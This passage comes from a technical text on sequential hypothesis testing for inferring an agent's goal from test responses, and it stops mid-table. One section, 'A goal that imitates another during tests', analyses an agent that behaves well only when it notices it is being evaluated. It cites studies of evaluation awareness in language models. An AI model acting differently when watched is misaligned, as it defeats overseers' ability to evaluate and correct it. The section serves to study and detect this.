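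ln N/D₁ + ln(N/δ)/D₀.

D₀ is the strength of the best mix of tests for the true goal. D₁ is the weakest separation between the true goal and any rival under any mix the tester might use, including those chosen for wrong goals. The first term therefore covers the time when a wrong goal may be the leading candidate, which Chernoff's analysis left out.

In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues with three hypotheses, two tests and δ = 10%, the first term is about 300,000 and the second is 3.4. In 100 simulated runs, choosing between the two tests at random was much faster than Chernoff's procedure. One of the tests was good at separating the true hypothesis from both rivals, and choosing at random meant running it half the time. Mukherjee and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which one test is the best for every pair of hypotheses, and Chernoff's procedure is close to optimal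 for these problems at any δ.

The usual remedy is to force some exploration. In *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, by Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), the tester occasionally ignores the leading goal and picks a test uniformly at random. They prove that the number of tests needed is still ln(1/δ)/D for small δ, assuming only that at least one test separates each pair of goals. Chernoff had already suggested similar schemes, such as exploring whenever the test number is a perfect square. In Mukherjee and colleagues' version, the tester explores with probability 1/√t at test t. This replaces D₁ with the strength of a uniform mix of tests, and the first term in their example drops from 300,000 to 2.1.

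Exploration takes up a larger share of a short search than of a long one. Under the perfect-square rule, the tester explores in three of the first nine tests but only ten of the first 100. If it instead explores on test t with probability 1/√t, it does so on average in about five of the first nine tests and 19 of the first 100. Hsu and Wang use a probability that falls even more slowly, as one over the fourth root of ln n, where n is the permitted average number of tests. This probability is still above one half when n is a million. Such schedules show that a limit is achievable, but they explore too much for a tester with a small budget.

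### Search and confirmation

Naghshvar and Javidi's main criticism of Chernoff's theory is that it ignores how the cost depends on the number of goals. They analyse the problem in two phases. While no goal is clearly ahead, the tester searches. Once some goal's probability passes a threshold above one half, the tester tries to confirm it, and goes back to searching if its probability falls below the threshold again. For a long list and a small δ, the total is about

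ln N/C + ln(1/δ)/D,

where C is the capacity from the last section, here in nats.

The coin example shows why the two phases need different tests. At the start of the free version, the best test puts half the types in each room. This splits the rivals of the true goal almost equally between left and right, so their combined prediction is close to a fair coin, while the true goal's prediction is the biased coin. The divergence between the two coins is 0.37 nats, which equals the capacity of 0.531 bits.

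Once A is the clear favourite, the tester learns much more from each test by setting A against all seven rivals together, which gives a divergence of 1.758 nats. An even split puts A in the same room as three of its rivals, so it can't separate A from them. If the tester uses all the even splits equally often, each rival is separated from A in only 4/7 of the tests. This lowers the divergence to 1.004 nats and raises the number of tests needed to confirm A at δ = 1% from 2.6 to 4.6.

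Using the confirming test too early is also wasteful. With eight equally likely types, putting A alone on the left yields 0.25 bits on average, less than half the yield of an even split.

Naghshvar and Javidi propose two policies that differ in how they measure a test. In its search phase, the first policy looks for a mix of tests that separates every pair of goals. As δ shrinks, it matches the number of tests Chernoff's procedure needs, but it has no good guarantee for long lists. The second policy compares each goal with the weighted average of all its rivals, as in the comparison with a fair coin. If every split is available and the error rate is always the same, the number of tests it needs grows as slowly as possible in both N and 1/δ. If errors become more common as the tester puts more types in a room, that number stays within a constant factor of the minimum.

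Their lower bound comes from measuring the tester's uncertainty in two ways. One test can reduce the entropy by at most C on average and increase the log-odds of a goal by at most D. The entropy limits progress early in the search, and the log-odds limit it towards the end.

The search phase can also take too many tests to be worth starting. Naghshvar and Javidi count a loss of one unit for each test and L units for a wrong answer. When the list is long, all its goals are equally likely and L is less than (ln N)/C, guessing without running any tests minimises the expected loss. With 1,024 goals and 10% errors, (ln N)/C is 18.8, so a tester who would rather be wrong than run 18 tests should probably just guess.

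The search term depends heavily on which tests are available. For tables like the restricted version's, where each test singles out one goal, Naghshvar and colleagues prove that the search term is of order N ln N/D. The confirmation term, ln(1/δ)/D, is 2.6 tests in both the free and restricted versions.

### Trading one kind of mistake for another

The probability of a wrong answer combines different mistakes. A tester may care more about overlooking an agent that wants A than about overlooking one that wants B. Hsu and Wang measure separately how quickly the probability of each mistake shrinks as the average number of tests grows. If the probability shrinks roughly like exp(−en), where n is the average number of tests, e is the *error exponent*.

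Suppose the only candidates are "wants A", "wants B" and "wants nothing", and the tester can show either A or B. When "wants nothing" is the leading candidate, showing A separates it only from "wants A", and showing B separates it only from "wants B". Chernoff's procedure shows each type half the time, so the exponents for missing an agent that wants A and for missing one that wants B are both 0.88. If the tester shows A three quarters of the time instead, the exponents become 1.32 and 0.44 respectively. Their sum is 1.758 however the tester divides the tests between A and B.

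With ten tests on average, and ignoring constant factors, the even mix gives each mistake a probability of about 1 in 6,600. The uneven mix lowers the probability of the first mistake to about 1 in 500,000 but raises that of the second to about 1 in 80.

Hsu and Wang prove that such trade-offs arise only between mistakes that end in the same answer. For example, changing the mix of tests used when "wants nothing" leads does not change the exponents for wrongly answering "A". With only two candidates there is no trade-off, because each answer can be wrong in only one way. There is also no trade-off if the tester cares only about the overall risk that a given answer is wrong. The largest possible error exponent for each answer is then that goal's own D, and the tester can achieve all of them at once. Their results also cover testers who can use some tests only at certain times or have a separate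 budget for each kind of test.

### Long lists and short budgets

For the usual list and error allowance, ln(1/δ)/D is a poor estimate of the total number of tests needed. The table compares it with other figures for the free version, with 10% errors and δ = 1%. The last row is a calculation for Chernoff's procedure without forced exploration, starting with all goals equally likely.

| Average number of tests | 8 goals | 1,024 goals | 1,048,576 goals |
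| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ln(1/δ)/D | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| ln N/C + ln(1/δ)/D | 8.3 | 21.5 | 40.3 |
| Antonini and colleagues' bound | 10.9 | 24.4 | 43.3 |
| Chernoff's procedure | about 9 | about 800 | about 820,000 |

The figure of 2.6 is impossible even for eight goals, since the information floor is 5.4 tests. Chernoff's procedure is still a good choice for a list that short. On long lists it is very slow, because it always tests the current leader alone. When all types start out equally likely, it has to work through them one by one, which takes about 0.8 tests per type. Naghshvar and Javidi point out that the same rule achieves the best possible error exponent when the number of goals is fixed. This is consistent with its slowness on long lists, because the time spent searching does not depend on δ and so does not affect the limit.

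The tester can check whether the limit is relevant by comparing the two terms of the two-phase formula. At 10% errors, D is 4.8 times C, so confirmation takes more tests than search only if δ is below about N^(−4.8). For eight goals, that is an error allowance of about 1 in 20,000. For 1,024 goals, it is about 4 in 10¹⁵, and hardly any tester needs to be that sure. With a more ordinary allowance, the tester should choose tests mainly for how well they search, and consider the confirming test only near the end. On a long list, using even splits throughout would roughly double the number of tests needed for confirmation, but at δ = 1% this adds only about 2.6 tests.

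A fixed budget causes another problem, because ln(1/δ)/D is an average for a tester who may stop at any time. Nitinawarat and colleagues work out an example equivalent to the restricted version with three types. At 10% errors, a tester who fixes both the number of tests and their order in advance can reach an error exponent of 0.34. One who fixes only the number, and always shows the current favourite, reaches at least 0.45. No procedure with a fixed number of tests can exceed 0.51, but a tester who may stop once the evidence is strong enough can reach 1.758. This tester does better by stopping early when the responses agree and saving the remaining tests for runs in which they conflict.

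## Candidate goals that behave almost alike

Chernoff's procedure needs about ln(1/δ)/D tests, where D is the evidence per test against the closest rival goal. The number of tests therefore grows without limit as D approaches zero. Sometimes D is small only because the tester is running the wrong tests. In other cases, even the best available test separates two goals only weakly, or not at all. A tester who still has two goals tied after 200 tests should find out why before running more, because repetition helps only if the tests provide some evidence.

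### A large difference in a few tests

Suppose the free version of the two-room example has two candidate goals. Under the first, the agent always chooses the room with A. The second is the same, except that the agent chooses H's room whenever H is alone. The two goals predict the same choice for 126 of the 127 ways to split the eight types, and opposite choices only for the split that puts H alone.

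If the agent errs one time in ten and the tester picks splits at random, separating these candidates at δ = 1% takes about 330 tests. A tester who finds the right split in the response table and repeats it needs 2.6 tests. The table helps only if someone included that split, which is easy when there are 127 splits and much harder when the tests are mazes or conversations.

### A small difference in every test

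Now suppose one candidate slightly prefers B to C, the other slightly prefers C to B, and the tester puts B in one room and C in the other. A common model of such choices is the *logistic rule*, under which the agent picks its preferred option with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here x is the *scaled gap*, the difference in value between the options divided by a measure of how erratic the agent is.

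The preferred option is e^x times as likely as the other. Each choice of B therefore adds x to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of "prefers B", and each choice of C subtracts x. If the agent does prefer B, the average gain per test is px − (1 − p)x = (2p − 1)x. Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(x/2), the divergence is

D = x tanh(x/2).

For small x, tanh(x/2) is close to x/2, so D is about x²/2 and the tester needs about 2 ln(1/δ)/x² tests. This is an inverse-square law, so halving the gap quadruples the number of tests. The table uses δ = 1%.

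| Probability of choosing B under each goal | x | D | x²/2 | Tests, ln(1/δ)/D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 against 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.758 | 2.414 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 against 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.549 | 0.603 | 8.4 |
| 0.6 against 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 57 |
| 0.55 against 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 | 230 |
| 0.51 against 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 5,760 |

The tester can also use the law to reduce the number of tests. If offering twice as much of B and C doubles the gap, the pair in the fourth row needs 58 tests instead of 230.

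Two goals may also agree on which option is better and disagree only about how much better. If their scaled gaps differ by a small amount d, the divergence is about p(1 − p)d²/2, which is largest when p is one half. Suppose both goals predict that the agent picks B about 95% of the time. If the tester moves B away until the agent is nearly indifferent, less than a fifth as many tests are needed.

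### Why no procedure avoids the cost

The lower bound in the last section assumed that a procedure's answer cannot carry more evidence than the responses behind it. Gan, Jia and Li (2021), in *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use a two-step argument that justifies this assumption for any pair of goals. Suppose a procedure names the right goal with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever of the two it is. Let Λ be the probability of the complete record of responses under "prefers B" divided by its probability under "prefers C".

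Take an agent that prefers B, and look at the runs in which the procedure answers "B". They have a total probability of at least 1 − δ. Dividing the probability of each run by its Λ gives the probability of the same run for an agent that prefers C, and these must add up to at most δ. The average of 1/Λ over the runs is therefore at most δ/(1 − δ). The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of ln Λ over them is at least ln((1 − δ)/δ). The same reasoning covers the runs that end in the wrong answer. The overall average of ln Λ is smallest when the procedure errs exactly as often as the tester allows, and it is then at least

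(1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).

The second step is Wald's identity. If the decision to stop depends only on responses already seen, the average total evidence equals the average number of tests times the evidence per test. Dividing the expression above by D therefore gives the lower bound. (If the tester can choose among several tests, D is the largest divergence that any of them offers for this pair.)

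At δ = 1% the expression is again 4.50 nats, so the 0.55-against-0.45 pair takes at least 224 tests on average. A tester who stops when one option leads by 23 choices is wrong 0.98% of the time and uses 225.5 tests on average, which is close to the minimum. A tester who must fix the number of tests in advance needs about 540.

### Long lists with a few close pairs

One close pair should not slow down the rest of the search. Suppose we add a ninth candidate to the free version, an agent that wants a smaller B ("small B"). Tests that keep B and small B in the same room cannot separate these two goals, but they separate other pairs by 1.758 nats. Tests that put B and small B in different rooms separate the two goals by only 0.02 nats, because an agent that wants either one will often settle for the other.

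Gan and colleagues call a table *s-separated* if every test separates every pair of goals by either zero or at least s. In this example s is 0.02. Their adaptive algorithm works as follows:

1. For each test, find the smallest non-zero divergence between any two goals, s(a), and plan to repeat the test on the order of ln(N/δ)/s(a) times.
2. Choose the test that is certain to eliminate the most goals per trial.
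3. Run all its repetitions, and keep only the goals whose predicted average is closest to the observed one.
4. Return to step 2 unless only one goal remains.

A test that puts B and small B in different rooms needs about 88 times as many repetitions as one that keeps them together. The tester therefore leaves it until last, and never runs it if the agent turns out to want something else. Each of the at most N − 1 rounds eliminates the true goal with probability at most δ/N, so the total risk of eliminating it stays below δ.

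Gan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the average cost is at most

(1/s) ln(N/δ) ln N

times that of the best adaptive procedure. One factor of ln N comes from the greedy choice, as in the noise-free search. The rest comes from replacing each single trial in the best procedure with a full set of repetitions.

Their other algorithm fixes the order of the tests in advance and lets the responses decide only when to stop. For each goal, it keeps a running total of the divergence from every rival, capped at a set level, and adds whichever test brings these totals closest to their caps, with extra weight for goals that are nearly there. It then repeats each test in the sequence several times. When all the totals for a goal reach the cap, the tester checks whether the actual responses favour that goal strongly enough to stop. Up to a constant, this costs at most

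(1/s)(1 + ln N/ln(1/δ)) ln(N ln(1/δ)/s)

times as much as the best fixed order. Neither guarantee depends on the number of available tests, which was the purpose of the work. Gan and colleagues had cancer blood tests in mind, with tens of hypotheses and billions of possible tests.

The factor 1/s makes both guarantees very loose when goals are close. If only weak tests can separate some goals, the number of tests the best procedure needs already grows as 1/s, so the guarantees allow a number that grows as 1/s². Gan and colleagues say this factor is hard to improve because their proof repeats each test about 1/s times.

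In their experiments they dropped this requirement. The adaptive version tried at most five repetitions in simulations and between 15 and 30 on medical data. A goal whose probability fell below δ/N no longer influenced the choice of test, but it stayed in the calculation, so its probability could recover after a run of misleading results. If no permitted number of repetitions could eliminate any goal, the tester ran single trials of the test with the largest total divergence between the remaining goals. The search stopped when one goal's probability exceeded 1 − δ.

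The simulations used 100 random tables with 25 hypotheses, 40 tests and two responses per test, and ran each table 2,000 times. The adaptive algorithm needed fewer tests than Naghshvar and Javidi's two-phase policy or random choice at every level of accuracy. The medical data came from COSMIC, a public catalogue of mutations in cancer patients. The task was to distinguish eight cancer types using the 23,135 tests that remained after Gan and colleagues removed those with identical predictions. The adaptive algorithm again needed the fewest tests. At low accuracy, even the fixed order beat Naghshvar and Javidi's adaptive policy. These results support the modified algorithms, which the guarantees do not cover.

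### Clusters of similar goals

Two goals that one test barely separates may be easy to separate with another. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Multi-Stage Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Clustered Hypotheses*, use this to avoid most of the extra testing. For each test, they group goals with similar predictions into clusters and pick one representative from each. The tester runs the test whose clusters are furthest apart until one representative leads all the others by ln(N/δ), then discards every goal outside that representative's cluster. The next stage uses a different test to divide the goals that remain.

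The true goal may not be its cluster's representative, so the tests could favour another cluster. The goals in each cluster must therefore behave similarly enough that the representative predicts the true goal's responses better than any goal outside the cluster does. With suitable clusters, the total risk of error is at most δ.

The simulation had 16 hypotheses and 17 tests, and each response was a number with a standard deviation of 1. In each of the first 16 tests, one hypothesis predicted an average of 3 and the rest predicted random averages between 0 and 1. In the last test, neighbouring hypotheses' predictions were 0.01 apart. By the inverse-square law, separating two neighbours with that test at δ = 10⁻⁵ takes about 230,000 responses.

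At that error allowance, Gan and colleagues' adaptive algorithm needed about 100 million responses on average. The multi-stage method needed about 500,000 without clusters and about 430 with them. When the responses followed an exponential distribution, the figures were 15 million, 152,000 and 125, respectively.

Most testers should expect a smaller contrast. Vershinin and colleagues tuned the cluster width by hand, and every hypothesis in their table stood out clearly in one test. They also compared their method with the original version of the other algorithm, which sets the number of repetitions by the closest pair, rather than the version Gan and colleagues had adjusted for small s. Clustering would not help distinguish B from small B if every test separated them by 0.02 nats or less.

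### Goals that no available test separates

If D is zero for every available test, no number of tests can tell the goals apart. Amin and Singh give two reasons this can happen with reward functions. *Representational* unidentifiability covers constant rewards and differences in units. *Experimental* unidentifiability means that different preferences produce the same behaviour in the environments tried so far.

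Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment exactly when they are identical after each is rescaled to put its best state at 1 and its worst at 0. Otherwise, some choice between two states, or between a state and a gamble, distinguishes them. A tester who can build any environment can therefore learn everything about a reward function except its scale and zero point, provided the function is not constant.

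Moving walls is sometimes enough to tell two candidate goals apart. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. The tester then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is four. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, and its discount factor is 0.8, then y is worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much to it as x, or about 21%.

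They also measured how accurately the value of each square could be inferred from behaviour in a single maze. In a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. The best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 for at least one square.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour in a fixed environment determines rewards except for changes to rewards for events that never happen and *potential shaping*, which adds rewards and penalties that cancel out over any complete route. For example, an agent might gain a point for pushing the door into a corridor and lose one for pushing the door out. The data have the same distribution with or without these additions, so no method of analysis can tell the two reward functions apart (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). A tester can distinguish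 them by making the first door lead somewhere else, so that the extra point no longer cancels.

### Acting on a partly identified goal

Sometimes a tester has to act before the tests have told the remaining goals apart. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the *feasible set* of all reward functions that fit the evidence. They choose the answer whose worst error over this set is smallest, and report that error with the answer. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set and treat it as the truth.

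In one example, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, but the observer doesn't know these numbers. The observer wants to know how much more Alice values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. A value picked arbitrarily from that range could be off by up to 1.64.

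The true difference is 0.39, so the midpoint is off by only 0.19, but the observer cannot know that. The range includes zero, so the observer cannot even tell which policy Alice prefers. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive similar limits on predicting what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour.

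### A goal that imitates another during tests

Suppose an agent wants H but behaves as if it wanted A whenever it notices a camera. If every test has a visible camera, the agent's row in the response table is the same as the row for A. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves more generally that if two goals lead to the same choices in every test situation, given whatever signs of testing the agent can see, then any set of results is as likely under one goal as under the other. The proof is short because the assumption is already close to the conclusion. The practical question is whether the tester can remove the signs.

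Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a grid where a bridge crosses lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use have them. One agent always avoids the lava. Another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut when they are missing. All three pass every test, though a few layouts without guardrails would expose the last two.

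If an agent can only partly tell when it is being tested, tests still give some evidence of how it will behave in use. Santos-Grueiro shows that its behaviour in tests and in use can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information, in nats, that the situation gives the agent about whether it is being tested. If a two-valued clue lets the agent guess correctly 55% of the time, I is 0.005, and the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limits how often the agent behaves differently, but not how much harm it causes on those occasions.

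Under the inverse-square law, the number of tests needed rises quickly as the agent gets better at noticing the camera. Suppose the agent errs one time in ten and notices the camera in 90% of tests. It then enters A's room 82% of the time, while an agent that really wants A does so 90% of the time. Ruling out the imitator at δ = 1% takes about 184 tests. If the agent notices the camera 99% of the time, it takes about 13,600. If the agent never errs, these numbers fall to 44 and 458, because a single visit to the wrong room would prove that the agent does not want A.

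Language models recognise many evaluations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two older models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of evaluations in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so counting such remarks can miss most of the recognition.

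Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable substitute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six models, and in all of them a simple classifier reading internal activations separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different activations, but not that the model took a given prompt for a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a § sign to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of detection methods they tried reliably predicted the sign from activations.

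An agent can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on open models' answers. A tester should therefore put the imitator on the list without assuming it is the likely answer.

### Sharper tests, merged goals and ties

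When two goals produce slightly different behaviour, building a sharper test is usually the best option. Replacing a test whose result has probability 0.55 under one goal and 0.45 under the other with one where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 saves about 227 trials. This is worthwhile if building the new test takes less work than running those trials. For a possible imitator, the sharper test is one that looks like ordinary use. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its sign to 99.7% of answers on a multiple-choice exam but to only 5% on a set of harmful requests, below the 15% on ordinary conversations.

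The tester may also have to make it harder for the agent to stay neutral. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports identifying agents' motivations from their movements almost perfectly, but their belief systems with less than 50% accuracy, because the agents could always behave neutrally. It suggests asking agents to explain their choices, or making them compete and negotiate with each other.

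Merging two goals makes sense when the tester would treat them the same way. Someone who only needs to know which shelf to stock can merge B and small B and skip the tests that separate them. But merging "wants A" with "imitates A when watched" would hide the most important difference, which is whether the agent still pursues A when nobody is watching.

Otherwise the tester should report a tie and list the remaining goals, their current odds and, if one is known, a test that would separate them. After 50 tests of the pair with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the odds in favour of the true goal are typically only about 2.7 to 1.

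## Identifying a class of goals instead of a single goal

A tester deciding whether to release an agent may only need to know whether its goal is acceptable. The tester then sorts the candidate goals into classes, grouping goals that call for the same decision even if they lead to quite different behaviour. The tester stops as soon as all the remaining goals belong to the same class. Golovin and colleagues call this problem *equivalence-class determination*. Identifying a single goal is the special case where every class contains one goal.

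The tester doesn't have to distinguish between goals in the same class, so it doesn't matter if no test can tell two of them apart. But if two indistinguishable goals are in different classes, like "wants A" and "imitates A when watched", the tester may never be able to determine which class the agent's goal belongs to.

### From one test to N − 1

In the free version of the two-room example, one test is enough to answer any question with two classes, because the tester can put the acceptable types in the left room and the unacceptable ones in the right room.

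In the restricted version, the number of tests depends on which classes the tester has to distinguish. If H is the only unacceptable type, the tester only has to show H. If G and H are both unacceptable, the tester may have to show both. In general, the worst case for eight types takes as many tests as there are types in the smaller class, because the tester has to rule out every type in one class or the other and each "stays out" rules out only one type.

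Adding the ninth candidate, "wants nothing", lets us ask whether the agent wants anything at all. This candidate is the centre of a star, so answering the question takes as many tests as identifying the goal, which is eight in the worst case. A yes/no question about the agent's goal can therefore take anywhere from one to N − 1 tests.

### Two greedy rules that can fail

Generalized binary search ignores the classes, so it can use most of its tests to separate acceptable goals from each other. Golovin and colleagues show this with n equally likely goals and n tests, each checking for a different goal. One goal is in a class by itself, and the other n − 1 make up the second class. Testing for the lone goal identifies the class in one test, but generalized binary search may take about n/2 tests on average.

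The restricted version with H unacceptable is the same problem with n = 8. Every test separates one goal from the other seven, so the search rule doesn't favour starting with H. Breaking ties alphabetically takes 4.4 tests on average. Breaking them at random lowers this to 3.2, but for a thousand types the average is still 334. If H is slightly less likely than the other types, it no longer ties with them, and the search always leaves it until the end.

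An obvious remedy is to run the test that is expected to reduce the entropy of the class probabilities the most. This works here because showing H reduces the entropy by an expected 0.54 bits, while showing any other type reduces it by 0.03.

The remedy fails when some tests are useful only in combination. Golovin and colleagues construct such a case, which we can adapt to the two rooms. Each agent cares about one of eight types, and either seeks it by going to the room that contains it or avoids it by going to the other room. If neither room contains that type, the agent enters neither. The tester wants to know which type the agent cares about, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it, so the 16 goals form eight classes of two. The tester can run Tests 1 to 3, a test with all eight types on the left, and the eight tests that show one type alone.

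If the agent goes left on Test 1, it either seeks one of A to D or avoids one of E to H. All eight types are still equally likely, so the response gives no information about the class. The test with everything on the left reveals only whether the agent seeks or avoids its type. Yet these four tests together always identify the type. A tester who looks only at the immediate gain in information never runs them, because showing a single type always gives some information about the class. This tester works through the types one by one instead.

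With eight types the loss is small, at 4.4 tests on average instead of 4. With 1,024 types it takes about 512 tests instead of 11, and the ratio grows as n/log n for n goals. Golovin and colleagues prove the same for every rule that scores a test only by its effect on the class probabilities, including the rule of choosing the test that most improves the tester's best guess. Generalized binary search does well in this example because each of the four tests halves the list of goals, but it did badly when only H was unacceptable.

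### Cutting edges between classes

Golovin and colleagues designed a rule that works in both examples. They named it EC², for "equivalence class edge cutting", and took the idea from Dasgupta's method of counting pairs of goals that remain to be separated. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two goals that are in different classes.
2. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of the two goals' prior probabilities.
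3. For each test, work out the expected weight of the edges it would cut. A response cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two goals.
4. Run the test with the largest expected cut, or the largest cut per unit of cost if tests differ in price.
5. Return to step 3 unless every edge is gone.

Take the free version with only Tests 1 to 4 and the unequal prior used earlier: 0.45 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 each for C and D, and 0.05 each for E, F, G and H. Suppose C and D are unacceptable. The total weight of the edges between two classes is the product of the classes' probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to list the edges. At the start, this total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

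If the agent goes left on Test 2, only A, B, E and F remain. All four are acceptable, so the response cuts the full 0.16. If the agent goes right, the remaining acceptable goals, G and H, have a total probability of 0.10, and the unacceptable goals, C and D, have 0.20. The edges between these two pairs have a total weight of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so the response cuts 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.14. The expected cut is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.154.

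| Test | Probability of "left" | Weight cut by "left" | Weight cut by "right" | Expected cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: ABCD left | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| 2: ABEF left | 0.70 | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.154 |
| 3: ACEG left | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.116 |
| 4: A left | 0.45 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.122 |

The tester runs Test 2 first. If the agent goes right, the tester then runs Test 1, which separates C and D from G and H. This takes 1.3 tests on average, and no other order of these tests takes fewer. Generalized binary search starts with Test 4 and takes 2.15 tests on average to reach the same result.

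The restricted version with H unacceptable has seven edges, all ending at H. Showing H always cuts all seven, while showing any other type cuts 1.75 on average. The example with seekers and avoiders has 112 edges. Test 1 cuts 84 of them whatever the agent does, while showing one type cuts 38.5 on average. EC² therefore counts halving the list of goals with Test 1 as progress, even though the class probabilities are unchanged, and it identifies the type in four tests.

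### Why greedy choice comes close to the best

EC² looks only one test ahead, but *adaptive submodularity*, a property that Golovin and Krause introduced, protects it from the kind of failure that affected the information rule. A score for each possible record of responses, such as the weight of the edges cut so far, is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from any given test never rises as more responses come in.

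Information about the class lacks this property. In the example with seekers and avoiders, Test 1 gives no information about the class at first, but gives a full bit once the tester knows that the agent is a seeker. The weight of cut edges does have the property, as Golovin and colleagues proved. So does the shrinkage that Dasgupta used to analyse generalized binary search.

To see why this helps, let Q be the score at which the tester can stop, and suppose some procedure always reaches it in at most k tests. Each test in that procedure gains no more on average, when its turn comes, than it would gain if the tester ran it now. The greedy test has the largest gain available now. So k times its gain is at least the distance still to go, and the greedy test closes at least 1/k of that distance on average. After j greedy tests, the average distance left is at most

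Q(1 − 1/k)ʲ ≤ Q e^(−j/k).

The distance between the score and Q has a smallest possible nonzero value, η, which for EC² is at least the weight of the lightest edge. Every goal has probability at least p_min, so if the score were still short of Q for any goal, the average distance would be at least p_min η. Once the average is below p_min η, the tester has a verdict whatever the goal.

Golovin and Krause show that this gives a worst case of at most ln(Q/(p_min η)) + 1 times the best possible. For EC², Q is at most 1 and η is at least p_min², so the ratio is at most 3 ln(1/p_min) + 1.

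The tester can also use the same inequality in reverse to set a limit on how well any procedure can do. In the example with C and D unacceptable, the total weight is 0.16 and the largest expected cut from one test is 0.154, so no single test is guaranteed to give a verdict.

Adaptive submodularity also saves computing time. A test's gain can't rise from one step to the next, so the tester can skip recalculating the gain of any test whose old gain is already below the best new one. This made Golovin and Krause's program about 4 to 40 times faster on two problems of choosing sensors. They also prove that without adaptive submodularity, even a poor approximation to the best procedure can be hard to guarantee.

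### The average-case guarantee and its corrections

A bound on the average number of tests is harder to prove, because the number varies from goal to goal. In 2011 Golovin and Krause claimed that the greedy rule's average number of tests is at most ln(Q/η) + 1 times the lowest possible average. For EC², this ratio came to 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1, which Golovin and colleagues stated as their main theorem.

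The proof was wrong. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, constructed an example in which a critical step fails. They had been examining another paper's theorem about identifying the class of an item, which relied on the same result. Golovin and Krause acknowledged the flaw and replaced their ratio with its square, (ln(Q/η) + 1)², under a stricter form of adaptive submodularity. They left open whether the original ratio was true. (Dasgupta's guarantee for generalized binary search has its own proof and did not depend on theirs.)

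Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, recovered a single logarithm without the stricter condition. If the best procedure averages c* tests and there are m tests to choose from, all equally expensive, the greedy rule averages at most

(c* + 1) ln(mQ/η) + 1.

They also found that capping a score can destroy adaptive submodularity, although Golovin and Krause's corrected paper still states that capping preserves it. Suppose, for example, that a test earns one point for certain in half of all cases, and ten points with probability 0.1 in the other half. Its expected gain is one point whether or not the tester knows which half the case is in. With the score capped at one point, the expected gain is 0.55 at first and rises to 1 if the tester learns that the case is in the first half.

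Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed the dependence on the number of tests. They proved a ratio of

4(1 + ln(Q/η)),

whatever the tests cost. Their theorem requires that the score depend only on the responses seen and reach the same maximum for every goal. EC² meets both conditions, because the responses determine which edges are gone and the total weight of the edges is the same whichever goal is true.

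The squared ratio also turned out to be false. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a tester who needs one success at the lowest possible cost. Four hidden coins each show heads with probability 0.28. Test a succeeds if coin 1 or coin 2 shows heads, test b if coin 3 or coin 4 does, and test c if coin 1 or coin 3 does. Tests a, b and c cost 1 each. Test d always succeeds but costs 3.6.

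The best order is a, b, d, with an average cost of 2.50. The greedy rule initially ranks a, b and c equally, so it may start with c. If c fails, the tester still has to run a and b to check coins 2 and 4, which raises the average cost to 2.88. That is 15% above the best, and a slight change in the costs removes the tie. The score here is either 0 or 1, so Q and η are equal and ln(Q/η) is zero. Both of Golovin and Krause's ratios would then be exactly 1, meaning that the greedy rule would always do as well as the best procedure. Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find a larger example where the greedy rule's cost is 30% above that of the best procedure.

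The table shows the four bounds for EC² when there are 1,000 equally likely goals and 1,000 tests of equal cost, and the best procedure takes 10 tests on average. It uses 1/p_min² as an upper limit on Q/η.

| Bound | Most tests EC² could average | Status of the general theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golovin and Krause, 2011 | 148 | False |
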